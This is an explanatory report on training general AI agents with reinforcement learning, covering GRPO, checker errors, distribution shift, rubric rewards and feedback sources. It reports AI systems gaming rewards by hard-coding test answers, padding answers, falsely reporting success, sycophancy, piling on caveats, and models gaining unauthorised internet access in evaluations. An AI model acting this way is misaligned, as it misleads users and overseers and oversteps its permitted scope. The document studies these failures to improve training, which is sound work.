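# Feedback quality and distribution shift in training general AI agents

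## How a general agent is trained and why its feedback is harder to trust

A general AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by acting on a computer. It runs commands, edits files, searches the web, reads the results and chooses its next step. Developers build such agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a procedure gives the attempt a numerical score, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, and the training tasks are only a sample of what people will later ask for. For either reason, a model can score well in training and behave badly in use.

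The *intended goal* is what the people who set the task want. The *reward* is the number the agent is trained to increase, and the *checker* (many papers say "verifier") is whatever produces that number. A checker may be a person, a program such as a test suite, a *reward model* trained on human or AI preferences to predict how good an output is, or an *AI judge*, which is a language model prompted to score another model's work. The *policy* is the trained model seen as a rule for choosing the agent's next action from what it observes. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final result, and the *environment* is the task, tools, files and scoring code for that attempt.

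### From predicting text to using tools

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large amount of text and code. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes pretraining on 27 trillion tokens, with priority for code and reasoning early on. A further phase increased the amount of text the model could handle at once from 4,000 tokens to 200,000. It focused on long agent records, since a log of commands and their outputs grows quickly. The model was then trained by imitation, followed by three rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, for agent tasks and for general behaviour.

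Training on tool use can begin well before reinforcement learning. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports adding records of tool use to the pretraining data, some of them from the developers' own reinforcement learning runs. When base models with and without these records were given the same follow-up training, the one with them trained more stably under reinforcement learning and reached a higher level. But if the checker in one run accepted bad work, records of that work can end up in the next model's pretraining data.

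Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, is the first step in turning a pretrained model into an agent. Developers collect records of tasks done well and train the model to reproduce them token by token. *ImagineAgent* (2026), a system for recognising how people interact with objects in images, was first trained by reinforcement learning without this step, and its policy called tools less and less often as training went on. Its developers suspect that the cause was a mismatch between the tools' outputs and the pretraining data, and they put imitation first from then on. Once a policy stops calling a tool, it produces no episodes in which calling it is rewarded, so reinforcement learning cannot strengthen that behaviour.

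Imitation cannot take a model much beyond its examples. *SENTINEL* (2026) contrasts supervised fine-tuning, which copies episodes that another policy generated, with agentic reinforcement learning, in which the policy makes its own tool calls, observes what the environment returns, and improves using a reward for the task or for steps within it.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the loop formally. An episode begins with an instruction. At each step, the policy samples an action, which includes its written reasoning, based on the instruction and everything that has happened so far. The environment then returns an observation. The episode ends when the agent completes the task or reaches a turn limit, which in the paper's experiments ranges from 5 turns for answering questions with a search engine to 30 for chores in a simulated household.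 The environment then gives a single reward between 0 and 1. Training aims to find the policy with the highest average reward. The simplest update computes, for each action in the episode, the change to the model that would make that action more likely, and applies that change in proportion to the episode's reward.

### What the update does with a reward

Used raw, rewards make a noisy signal. A reward of 1 on a task that the policy always solves carries no information, while a 1 on a task it nearly always fails carries a lot. Training methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy would have done anyway, and call the difference the *advantage*. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second model to supply the baseline, typically one about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO,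 which makes several attempts at the same task and compares them with one another. For attempt i in a group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Eight attempts per task is a realistic group. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a run that trained the GLM-5.2 model on coding tasks in a terminal, with eight attempts at each of eight tasks in every batch. Suppose that one of the tasks is to repair a bug, that the checker is a test suite, and that two of the eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8, which comes to 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, each failing one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58,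 and the eight values sum to zero. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight inside the square root, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, along with group size and the diversity of rewards, among the things that the estimate depends on.)

Suppose the test suite accepts an attempt that hard-codes the answers to the tested inputs (a *false positive*) and rejects a correct repair over a formatting detail (a *false negative*).

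| Attempt | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a faultless checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaired the bug | 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Hard-coded the answers to the tested inputs | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Repaired the bug, output in an unexpected format | 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 4 to 8 | Left the bug in place | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The hard-coded answers get exactly the same reinforcement as the real repair, and the second real repair gets the same discouragement as the five failures. The formula uses only rewards, so the update can't distinguish these cases. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, states more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

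Dividing by the standard deviation gives some errors more weight than others. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it raises the advantage on questions where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. If only one of eight attempts is rewarded, its advantage is +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight with pass-or-fail rewards. When the task is beyond the policy's ability, that lone success is quite likely to be a trick or a fluke. On an easy task, if the checker wrongly rejects one good attempt and passes the other seven, the rejected attempt gets −2.65. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A checker that wrongly passes all eight bad attempts therefore does less harm in that group than one that wrongly passes only one. Some later variants drop the standard deviation,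 which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.

GRPO in its original form also assigns the same advantage to every token of an attempt when the reward comes only at the end. This simplification is tolerable for a short mathematical answer. But in an agent's episode, if the tests pass at the end, training makes a pointless detour more likely along with the useful search and the final edit.

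The full method slows changes to the policy in two ways. It clips the gain from moving any token's probability too far in one update, and it subtracts a penalty based on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. Both apply whether the policy is moving toward good or bad behaviour.

### Three settings compared

Machine learning has long had to work with imperfect scores. General agents add to this problem because many of their tasks come with no score at all. An Atari game has a score and a board game has a winner, but answering someone's email or running a business has neither, so the objective is available only indirectly, through what the user intends. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) starts from this difficulty and proposes training a reward model on the user's feedback, then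 training the agent against that model. The score itself then becomes a learned estimate. The table compares general agents with supervised learning, where a model fits fixed labelled examples, and with reinforcement learning benchmarks, where a simulator supplies an exact score.

| | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning benchmark | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines success | Whoever labelled the examples | The author of the game or simulator | The people who set the task, through a checker that someone has to build |
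| Is the score exact? | Yes against the label, though a label can be wrong | Yes, as a count of the game's own points | Seldom; it estimates the intended goal |
| How many steps share one signal | One prediction per label | Anything from one move to a whole game | Often an entire episode of tool calls |
| Can the learner influence the scorer? | No, the labels are fixed | Only through bugs in the simulator | Often: the agent writes what a judge reads, and may have access to the tests |
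| Does use resemble training? | Usually, if new examples come from the same source | Yes, it is the same simulator | Only in part: users bring new tools, files and requests |

The problems in the table make one another worse. When a single reward covers an episode of dozens of actions, a false positive reinforces all of them at once, and developers have little evidence of which action earned the reward. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out scientific work, attributes collapsed and stalled training runs on long tasks to rewards that are sparse and hard to verify. The agent's influence over its feedback matters most for trust. A classifier's output doesn't change the label on a photograph, so a labelling error is a fixed flaw in the data. But a coding agent may work in the same file system as the tests that will grade it, so it can introduce new errors in its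 own favour.

Outsiders also have difficulty judging whether an agent's training was sound. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, a released research agent typically comes with its policy and training data but without a reward specification that others could rerun, so they cannot test the reward.

### The boat that never finished the race

A score can be exact and still measure the wrong thing. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) gives the standard example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People understand the goal of the game as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly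 knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the course.

The scoring code had no bug, and the agent met nothing unfamiliar because it trained and raced in the same game. DeepMind (2020) later described the target points as a shaping reward, which is given along the way to make a task easier to learn, and observed that this reward had changed the best strategy from racing to circling. If that is right, a stronger algorithm or a longer training run would only have made the boat better at circling. Earning reward in a way that does not achieve the intended goal is called *reward hacking*. OpenAI suggested human demonstrations as one remedy, and thought that even a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's episodes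 might have prevented the circling.

### Wrong feedback and missing feedback

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorted accidents in machine learning by where the process goes wrong. The designers may write down the wrong objective. They may know the right one but find it impractical to evaluate often. Or they may have the right objective and still get bad behaviour because the training data were too few or poorly chosen. The paper's running example was an office-cleaning robot. It might switch off its vision if it were rewarded for seeing no mess, and even after being trained well in an office it might be dangerous on a factory floor. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) used a similar division to build small test environments. Some tested specification, meaning whether the reward expresses what the designers want, and others tested robustness. The paper's two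 baseline algorithms learned to optimise the visible reward quite well but did poorly on both kinds of test.

For an agent built on a language model, it is useful to distinguish situations that appeared in training from those that did not. The *feedback problem* occurs when the reward is wrong in situations the agent saw in training, and the boat race is purely a problem of this kind. The *generalization problem* occurs when the reward is right in training but does not determine what the agent will do in situations that never appeared there.

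Even with a perfect checker, the bug-repairing agent could learn to delete real data without asking. Every training episode ran in a disposable copy of a project, where deleting a database did no harm. A policy that would always ask before deleting real data and a policy that never would can behave identically in all of those episodes. They then earn identical rewards, so training does not favor either one. Which policy the developers get depends on the pretrained model, the choice of tasks and some luck. Scoring the same episodes more accurately cannot help, because the two policies do not differ in them. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization when such an agent goes on to competently pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

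The independence also holds in the other direction, because generalizing well does not correct faulty feedback. If training rewarded a policy for passing tests by any means, and the policy applied what it learned perfectly to every new project, it would pass tests by any means in all of them, whereas a policy that generalized less well would carry the fault into fewer projects.

Xi and colleagues found that training a language model to earn high rewards in one environment can do little for its performance in others. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time, then tested each trained model in all five. Across the ten runs, scores in the training environment rose by between 15 and 79 points, while the average change over the other four environments was between −3 and +7. The largest single drop occurred when the 7-billion model was trained in BabyAI,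 a simulated grid world. Its BabyAI score rose from 67.0 to 88.8, but its score in WebShop, a simulated online store, fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Testing only in BabyAI would have missed this drop. Bad feedback is an unlikely explanation, because BabyAI's rewards came from the simulator itself. Xi and colleagues link weak transfer to differences in the background knowledge that tasks need and in the form of observations and actions, and they got more balanced results by training on a mixture of environments. The models were small, and the one trained in BabyAI became less competent in WebShop, which is a milder failure than skilfully pursuing a wrong goal.

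### Three forms of distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent or checker was trained on and those it now encounters. The term covers three things that call for different responses.

The inputs can change while the right answer to each one stays the same. For example, an agent trained on small Python projects with thorough tests may be given a large project in another language with no tests. The standard for a good repair is the same, but the agent has never practised on a project like this. Training on a wider range of tasks helps here, as the mixed-environment result suggests.

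The right answer can also change while the input stays the same. For example, a shop may lower the refund that its support agent can approve from 100 dollars to 50, or a software library may withdraw a function that used to be the correct choice. The more firmly training fixed the old answer, the more reliably the agent now gets it wrong. Checkers become outdated in the same way. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a reward that is computed against an old copy of the web and so reinforces confident retrieval of outdated facts.

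The remaining form of distribution shift needs no change in the outside world. Each update changes what the policy does, and so changes the situations it gets into and the outputs the checker receives. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, calls this an auto-induced distribution shift and gives the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change its users' tastes, and therefore its own future data. In agent training, the shift affects the checker as well as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* tried retraining the reward model on the policy's fresh outputs, mixed with 10 percent of older data, because an old reward model might no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. Gupta and Joshi report checkers that lost accuracy as the model they graded grew stronger. If nobody corrects the checker, the run can end in overoptimization, where the measured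 score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

Leike and colleagues considered distribution shift more serious for the reward model than for the policy. If new observations cause a policy to fail, further training can sometimes repair it, provided that the reward model is still sound. Further training can't be relied on when the reward model itself has failed, because that training would use its scores. A reward model that was accurate on everything the starting model wrote may fail to generalize partway through a run, and then give wrong rewards to outputs that did not exist when its developers tested it.

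## Writing an open-ended goal so that it can be checked

To judge a checker, a developer needs a statement of what the agent should achieve. A good test suite is close to such a statement for a bug fix, but for a request such as "brief me on this question", somebody has to write the statement, and anything they leave out may never affect the reward.

### What the statement has to cover

Suppose that a city transport office wants an agent to report whether lower speed limits have reduced road injuries. "Write a thorough briefing on speed limits" leaves nearly everything to the checker. A fuller statement might look like this:

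| Part | For the briefing |
|---|---|
| Intended result | A councillor who reads only the briefing can tell whether injuries fell, by roughly how much, and how strong the evidence is |
| Permitted means and scope | Published studies and the office's injury records, without changing them; no emails to researchers, no purchases |
| Constraints | Two pages; nothing that identifies an injured person |
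| Evidence of success | The main estimate agrees with one that an analyst worked out beforehand, and every figure appears in its source |
| If the task cannot be done | Say so, name the missing data and list the places searched; do not substitute another city's figures |

Nobody can observe during training whether a councillor would come away well informed, so success has to be judged from other evidence, here an analyst's estimate and a check of the sources. An agent can hack the reward where that evidence differs from the intended result. One way to reduce the difference is to work out what the user wants before choosing any evidence. The rubric writers in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) first read several model responses to a request, then restate in their own words what the user wants and why. Without this step, a rubric for "improve my Spanish" can reward beginner vocabulary lists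 even if the user isn't a beginner.

Limits on means are safer written as instructions than as claims about the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they had no internet access when they did, and Anthropic thinks this may have led them to question whether the systems they saw were real. It now asks its evaluation partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if an agent discovers that it has access, whereas the claim forbids nothing. The advice concerns cybersecurity tests, but the same reasoning makes "do not email researchers" safer than "you have no email account".

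Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each task is solvable in principle. When agents find that a target is offline, they often look for another way to finish, which makes them more likely to leave the permitted scope. For the briefing, the analyst would check that the injury records cover years before and after the change.

### Tests, rubrics, comparisons and principles

An outcome test checks the end state, such as whether the tests pass or the number matches. It is easy to run but ignores how the agent got there. Language models sometimes reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through a step that their working doesn't support. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that scoring the reasoning as well as the answer cut such cases from 175 to 50. With an agent, an outcome test can also miss side effects, such as records the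 agent deleted on the way to a passing result.

A *rubric* is a list of separate criteria, often weighted, against which a person or an AI judge scores an open-ended answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) requires that evaluators can verify each criterion independently and reproducibly. A rubric leaves out any criterion its writer did not think of. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that rubrics written by a language model straight from the user's request can omit essential criteria, and a response can then violate those requirements without losing points.

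A pairwise comparison under stated criteria asks which of two answers is better, and in what respect. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have a judge list the differences between two responses and write weighted criteria that fit those differences. The judge then gives each criterion a verdict v from −2 to 2, and a program outside the judge computes the overall preference:

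s = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

If one briefing is much more accurate (weight 3, verdict +2) but covers slightly less (weight 1, verdict −1), its score is (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25. To save computation, training compares each attempt with one randomly chosen attempt from the same group. When Jia and colleagues changed only the source of the reward, the average over five benchmarks was 71.3 with these pairwise criteria, 69.4 with the same principles applied to one response at a time, and 68.4 with a conventional reward model. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks, and the pairwise run scored a point lower than the reward-model run on one of the others.

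Comparisons rank outputs without measuring how good any of them is. If every briefing in a group reaches the wrong conclusion, the best-written one still ranks first and training reinforces it. Jia and colleagues therefore add pass-or-fail checks wherever a program can run them, for example to test whether the length is right or the answer matches a known one.

Written principles are the most general form. A constitution is a short list of principles that a developer writes for a model, and a model specification is a longer document on how the model should behave and which instructions take priority. Principles leave open how they apply to a particular case and what to do when they conflict, so someone, usually an AI judge, has to interpret them. Jia and colleagues give their judge principles that govern how it writes and prioritizes criteria and which failures it may never excuse. They started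 from an expert's draft, tried many edits, and kept those that raised agreement with about 2,000 human preference labels. Restoring the expert's draft, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, lowered accuracy on RewardBench v2, a test of reward models, from 90.7 to 85.4 percent. The wording of principles therefore matters, and developers can test it before training anything.

### Rubrics as Rewards, step by step

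Rubrics began as a tool for evaluation. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used them as the reward in GRPO training. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, they gave a language model the question and a reference answer, and asked it for 7 to 20 criteria that could be used without outside knowledge. The model also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). The rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average.

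The policy, a model with 7 billion parameters, then wrote 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning the rubric into a number. In *explicit aggregation* the judge decides yes or no on every criterion, and a program computes

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which earn credit when the response avoids the mistake. In *implicit aggregation* the judge reads the response alongside the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to lie between 0 and 1.

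Under explicit aggregation, a response can get an essential fact wrong and still score high. In one published rubric, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours, and the reference answer is about 150 milliequivalents. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. A response that recommends 400 milliequivalents but meets every other criterion scores 4.3/5.3 = 0.81, even though the instructions for writing these rubrics define an essential criterion as one whose absence makes the response invalid.

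Gunjal and colleagues tested the trained models on HealthBench, which has 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Implicit aggregation did best overall, with relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond over training on a judge's direct 1-to-10 rating without a rubric. Applying the same four generic criteria to every question worked less well because they missed what each question required. Part of the HealthBench gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly, since it judged both the training and the test. The gain on the multiple-choice questions is much smaller but also much less exposed to this problem.

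Reference answers matter a good deal. In a separate comparison on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, training with model-written rubrics scored 35.9 percent when the rubric writer had seen a reference answer and 32.0 percent when it had not. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8 percent. Direct ratings gave 23.9 percent without a reference and 31.7 percent with one. Splitting quality into criteria thus helped even without a reference, but it did about as well as simply showing the judge a good answer. (Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric variant as significantly better than rating against a reference. The difference in their table is 0.3 points.)

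### Missing criteria and reversed criteria

An incomplete rubric still rewards roughly the right behavior, but a reversed one trains the policy to do the opposite of what its makers want. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) tested training on deliberately damaged rubrics. It classes removing half the criteria as mild damage and inverting or negating criteria as severe. On a 500-conversation subset of HealthBench, the starting model scored 23.4. Ordinary rubric training raised the score to 43.7 with ambiguous criteria and lowered it to 4.3 with negated ones.

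Reversals also happen by accident. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more of the score on requirements that an expert panel considered less essential. A rubric can also have the wrong sign on an item. *Rubrics as Rewards* prints two example rubrics, each with a pitfall weighted −1. The first pitfall, "Does not mention the risks" of overcorrection, describes a bad answer, but the second, from a chemistry rubric, says the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, which is true of a good answer. A program that applied the −1 literally to both would penalise the good chemistry answer. In tests of reward models, *C2* (2026) found that low-quality rubrics made a judge less accurate than it was with no rubric.

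The harm from missing criteria is mild only by some measures. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions using a judge that agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 92 percent of criteria. The panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8 percent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model's responses on 78.4 percent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

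The main cause is probably the content of the rubrics rather than judge error, because the same frontier models gave both verdicts. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted material carried 8.6 percent. A writer can list the facts an answer should mention, but not all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. HealthBench also puts most of its weight, 76.1 percent, on things being present, so a good HealthBench score is weak evidence that an incomplete rubric did no harm.

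Rubric writers can find some gaps before training. *Rubricon* (2026) tests a draft rubric against deliberately flawed answers and adds a criterion for each concrete fault that the draft fails to penalise. The new criteria must concern whether the answer is right, since a correct answer can usually be derived in many valid ways. *Rubricon* also splits broad criteria into separate ones, which helps because judges often give credit when a response meets only half of a two-part criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues found that this was the largest single category of judge error. Splitting can go too far, however. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* recommends the smallest unit that still means something, because confidently wrong answers can otherwise earn partial credit.

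### A briefing scored on five criteria

For example, suppose the rubric for the transport office's briefing has five equally weighted criteria. The agent writes some briefings that are correct and terse, and others that fill two pages but get the main finding wrong.

| Criterion | Correct, terse | Wrong, padded |
|---|---|---|
| The main finding is correct | 1 | 0 |
| The answer comes in the first paragraph | 1 | 1 |
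| Each main claim has a source | 1 | 1 |
| The briefing explains the background | 0 | 1 |
| The briefing discusses opposing evidence | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | **0.6** | **0.8** |

In a group of four correct and four wrong briefings, the mean score is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1. GRPO gives each wrong briefing an advantage of +1 and each correct one −1, even though the judge made no mistake on any criterion.

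Giving correctness more weight can put this pair in the right order. With weight w on correctness and 1 on everything else, the terse briefing scores (w + 2)/(w + 4) and the padded one 4/(w + 4), so the correct briefing scores higher once w exceeds 2. But the necessary weight grows with the number of other criteria that a wrong answer can meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) includes a rubric of this type in its comparisons, with triple weight on critical criteria. Only 13.5 percent of its criteria counted as critical, while 11.3 percent were duplicates, which double the weight of whatever they repeat.

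Giving credit only when the main finding is correct is more robust. The reward becomes c × (criteria met)/5, where c is 1 if the main finding is correct and 0 if not. The terse briefing still scores 0.6, but the padded one drops to 0, so the terse briefing's advantage becomes positive and the padded one's becomes negative.

The score now depends heavily on whether the checker judges the main finding correctly. If it wrongly accepts the padded briefing's main finding, that briefing meets all five criteria and scores 1.0, against 0.6 for the correct one. If it wrongly rejects a correct finding, a good briefing scores 0. The condition covers only the main finding, so a briefing that gets this right but invents several details can still get full marks. Padding can also still raise a correct briefing's score, because background and opposing evidence are worth 0.4 and no criterion penalises length.

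The condition can also remove the training signal, because eight wrong briefings now all score zero. Similarly, an ordinary criterion that every attempt meets, or that none meets, adds the same amount to every score and cancels out of the advantage. *RuACT* (2026) found that this was true of 60.88 percent of the question-criterion pairs it examined. If early briefings all get the finding wrong but differ in how much background they include, a plain weighted sum trains the agent only on the background.

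### Scoring "I could not do this"

The repaired briefing score has another flaw. It gives 0 both to a wrong briefing and to an honest report that the data do not exist, so the agent loses nothing by guessing. To discourage guessing, the score has to be lower for a wrong briefing than for an abstention.

Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, and let q be the probability that the agent's answer is right. Answering has an expected reward of q − (1 − q)L, which is above zero only when

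q > L/(1 + L)

With L = 0 the threshold is zero, and any answer with some chance of being right beats admitting failure. L = 1 sets the threshold at 50 percent, L = 3 at 75 percent and L = 9 at 90 percent. The value of L should reflect how much worse a wrong briefing is than no briefing. If a correct briefing can earn only a fraction s of the marks, the threshold rises to L/(s + L). With L = 1 and s = 0.6, the agent should answer only when it is at least 62.5 percent confident.

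Two methods from 2025, TruthRL and Reinforced Hesitation, use this scheme. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes TruthRL as the case L = 1, and Reinforced Hesitation as training a separate model for each of several penalties. Each penalty fixes one trade-off between answering often and answering correctly. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, instead varies the reward by question. The reward for declining to answer is the estimated chance that the agent would have failed, so answering has the higher expected reward when success is more likely than failure. The method also deducts reward when the agent declines too often across a batch. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining can cut wrong answers substantially without a severe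 loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

The threshold describes what a well-calibrated agent should do, but training may not produce such an agent. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied training that gives a guaranteed reward b for a verdict nobody checks and a larger reward r for an attempt that a checker accepts. In one experiment, the unchecked verdict was "I don't know" and the attempt was an answer to a school mathematics problem. Their simplest prediction is that the model will keep making attempts if pr/b is above 1, where p is its success rate before training. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed into giving the unchecked verdict almost everywhere, but runs far enough below 1 did.

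The same rule applies to the penalty scheme. Adding L to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and makes the rewards 1 + L for a right answer, L for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The model in the mathematics experiment was right 70.1 percent of the time when it answered, so by this rule a penalty above about 2.3 would put it at risk of declining nearly every problem, including ones it can solve.

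Close to the line, the outcome depends on whether the model improves quickly enough. On logic puzzles with pr/b = 0.95, all four runs with a real checker dipped and then recovered, because successful attempts became more common before the model stopped attempting the puzzles. All four runs that rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, collapsed. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore recommend starting with a large reward for successful attempts and reducing it once the success rate has risen. For abstention, this would mean starting with a small L and raising it later, although they tested the schedule only on the puzzles.

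An agent's report of failure also needs checking. In a 2026 training run, Anthropic saw a model pile on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. A checker that rewards humble phrasing will teach the agent to produce it, so the briefing specification requires the name of the missing data and a list of the places searched. A checker can compare both with the record of the episode.

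### Can anyone list the criteria in advance?

One objection to this approach is that no list of criteria for an open-ended goal is complete. For example, five yes-or-no criteria sort every possible briefing into at most 32 groups, and two briefings in the same group get the same reward however much they differ otherwise. Chen and colleagues make the general point that any finite, fixed set of criteria fails to capture some possible true reward.

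The list of criteria used in training does not have to be complete, because it only has to rank the attempts that the policy actually makes, but those attempts change. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fiction against a fixed rubric. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its starting version did not consistently improve. They got better results by comparing attempts in pairs and introducing a new criterion every 100 steps, with half the weight on the newest. The model kept improving past 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the starting model's 70.5 percent of the time. However, every criterion was on the list from the start, so the result supports introducing criteria gradually and comparing attempts, but it provides little evidence about faults that nobody listed.

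Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered a different reply in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They treat the stated reward as evidence about the goal. A designer writes a reward with certain training situations in mind, and presumably chooses one that leads to good behaviour there. By Bayes' rule,

P(goal | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | goal) × P(goal)

where the first factor on the right is large if an agent pursuing the stated reward *in the training situations* would serve that goal well. In their example, a designer rewards a robot for crossing terrain and never thinks of lava. The stated reward fits goals under which lava is harmless and goals under which it is disastrous, so a cautious robot goes around it. For the briefing, suppose that in every case the rubric's author considered, the longer briefings were also the more accurate ones. The rubric then cannot reveal which of the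 two the author cared about. An agent that finds them in conflict should ask, or write something acceptable either way.

The method needs a prior that includes the true goal and a realistic model of how people write rewards, which are both hard to supply for a request in ordinary language. It also doesn't fit easily into GRPO, which uses only the score, so the inference has to happen in the checker or when someone writes the rubric. Restating the user's intent before writing criteria is an informal version of the method. A judge that gives one overall rating could also mark down a fault that no criterion names, although *Rubrics as Rewards* prompts its judge to rate a response by how well it satisfies the rubric. Giving the judge that freedom makes its guess about the goal part of the reward, and the policy can learn to exploit that guess too.

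## Choosing the source of feedback

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight, the booking tool returns an error, and the agent replies that the flight is booked. A program that queries the airline's records will find no reservation. An expert or an AI judge will catch the false claim if they have the tool's log, but can easily miss it if they read only the conversation. The user never sees the log and may well give the reply a thumbs-up, only to discover at the airport, perhaps weeks later, that they have no ticket. The same reply can therefore receive opposite rewards under the same written goal, depending on who or what scores it.

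| Source | What it covers | What it misses | Cost and delay | Usual way agents game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program or test suite | The end state, for whatever its author encoded | Side effects and requirements that nobody encoded | Work to write, cheap to run; seconds or minutes | Passing by another route, such as hard-coding answers |
| Reward model | Features of outputs that past raters preferred | Facts those raters did not check; unfamiliar outputs | Many comparisons beforehand, then cheap and immediate | Length, tone, agreement |
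| AI judge | Any text it receives, against written criteria | Claims it has no means of verifying | One or more model calls per attempt; seconds | Wording and formats that trigger approval |
| Expert rater | Subtle errors in the expert's field | Consequences that come after the rating | Highest cost per item; hours or days | Persuasive but wrong work |
| End user | Whether the answer pleased this person | Hidden actions, later harm, users who never react | Nearly free; quick but sparse | Flattery, false reports of success |
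| Measured outcome | What happened afterwards | Which action caused it; anything unmeasured | Often cheap to record; days to years | Changing the measurement instead of the thing measured |

Developers often combine several sources, which helps only to the extent that the sources fail in different ways.

### Programs, AI judges and experts

A program checks only what its author wrote into it, which is often narrower than the goal. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models should infer a general rule from examples. The checker tested only whether each example got the right label, so trained models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule. Formal proof checkers have a similar limit, since they verify that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement correctly translates the original problem.

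AI judges can score work that no program can test, but they lean toward accepting it. Some have approved a response consisting of a single colon. Using several judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes.

A judge's instructions can also bias its feedback. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied *sycophancy*, which they define as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or resistance. From 3,602 values, they picked 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage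 points more common with the rubrics that emphasised these values. Randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others, so the danger comes from particular criteria that sound harmless.

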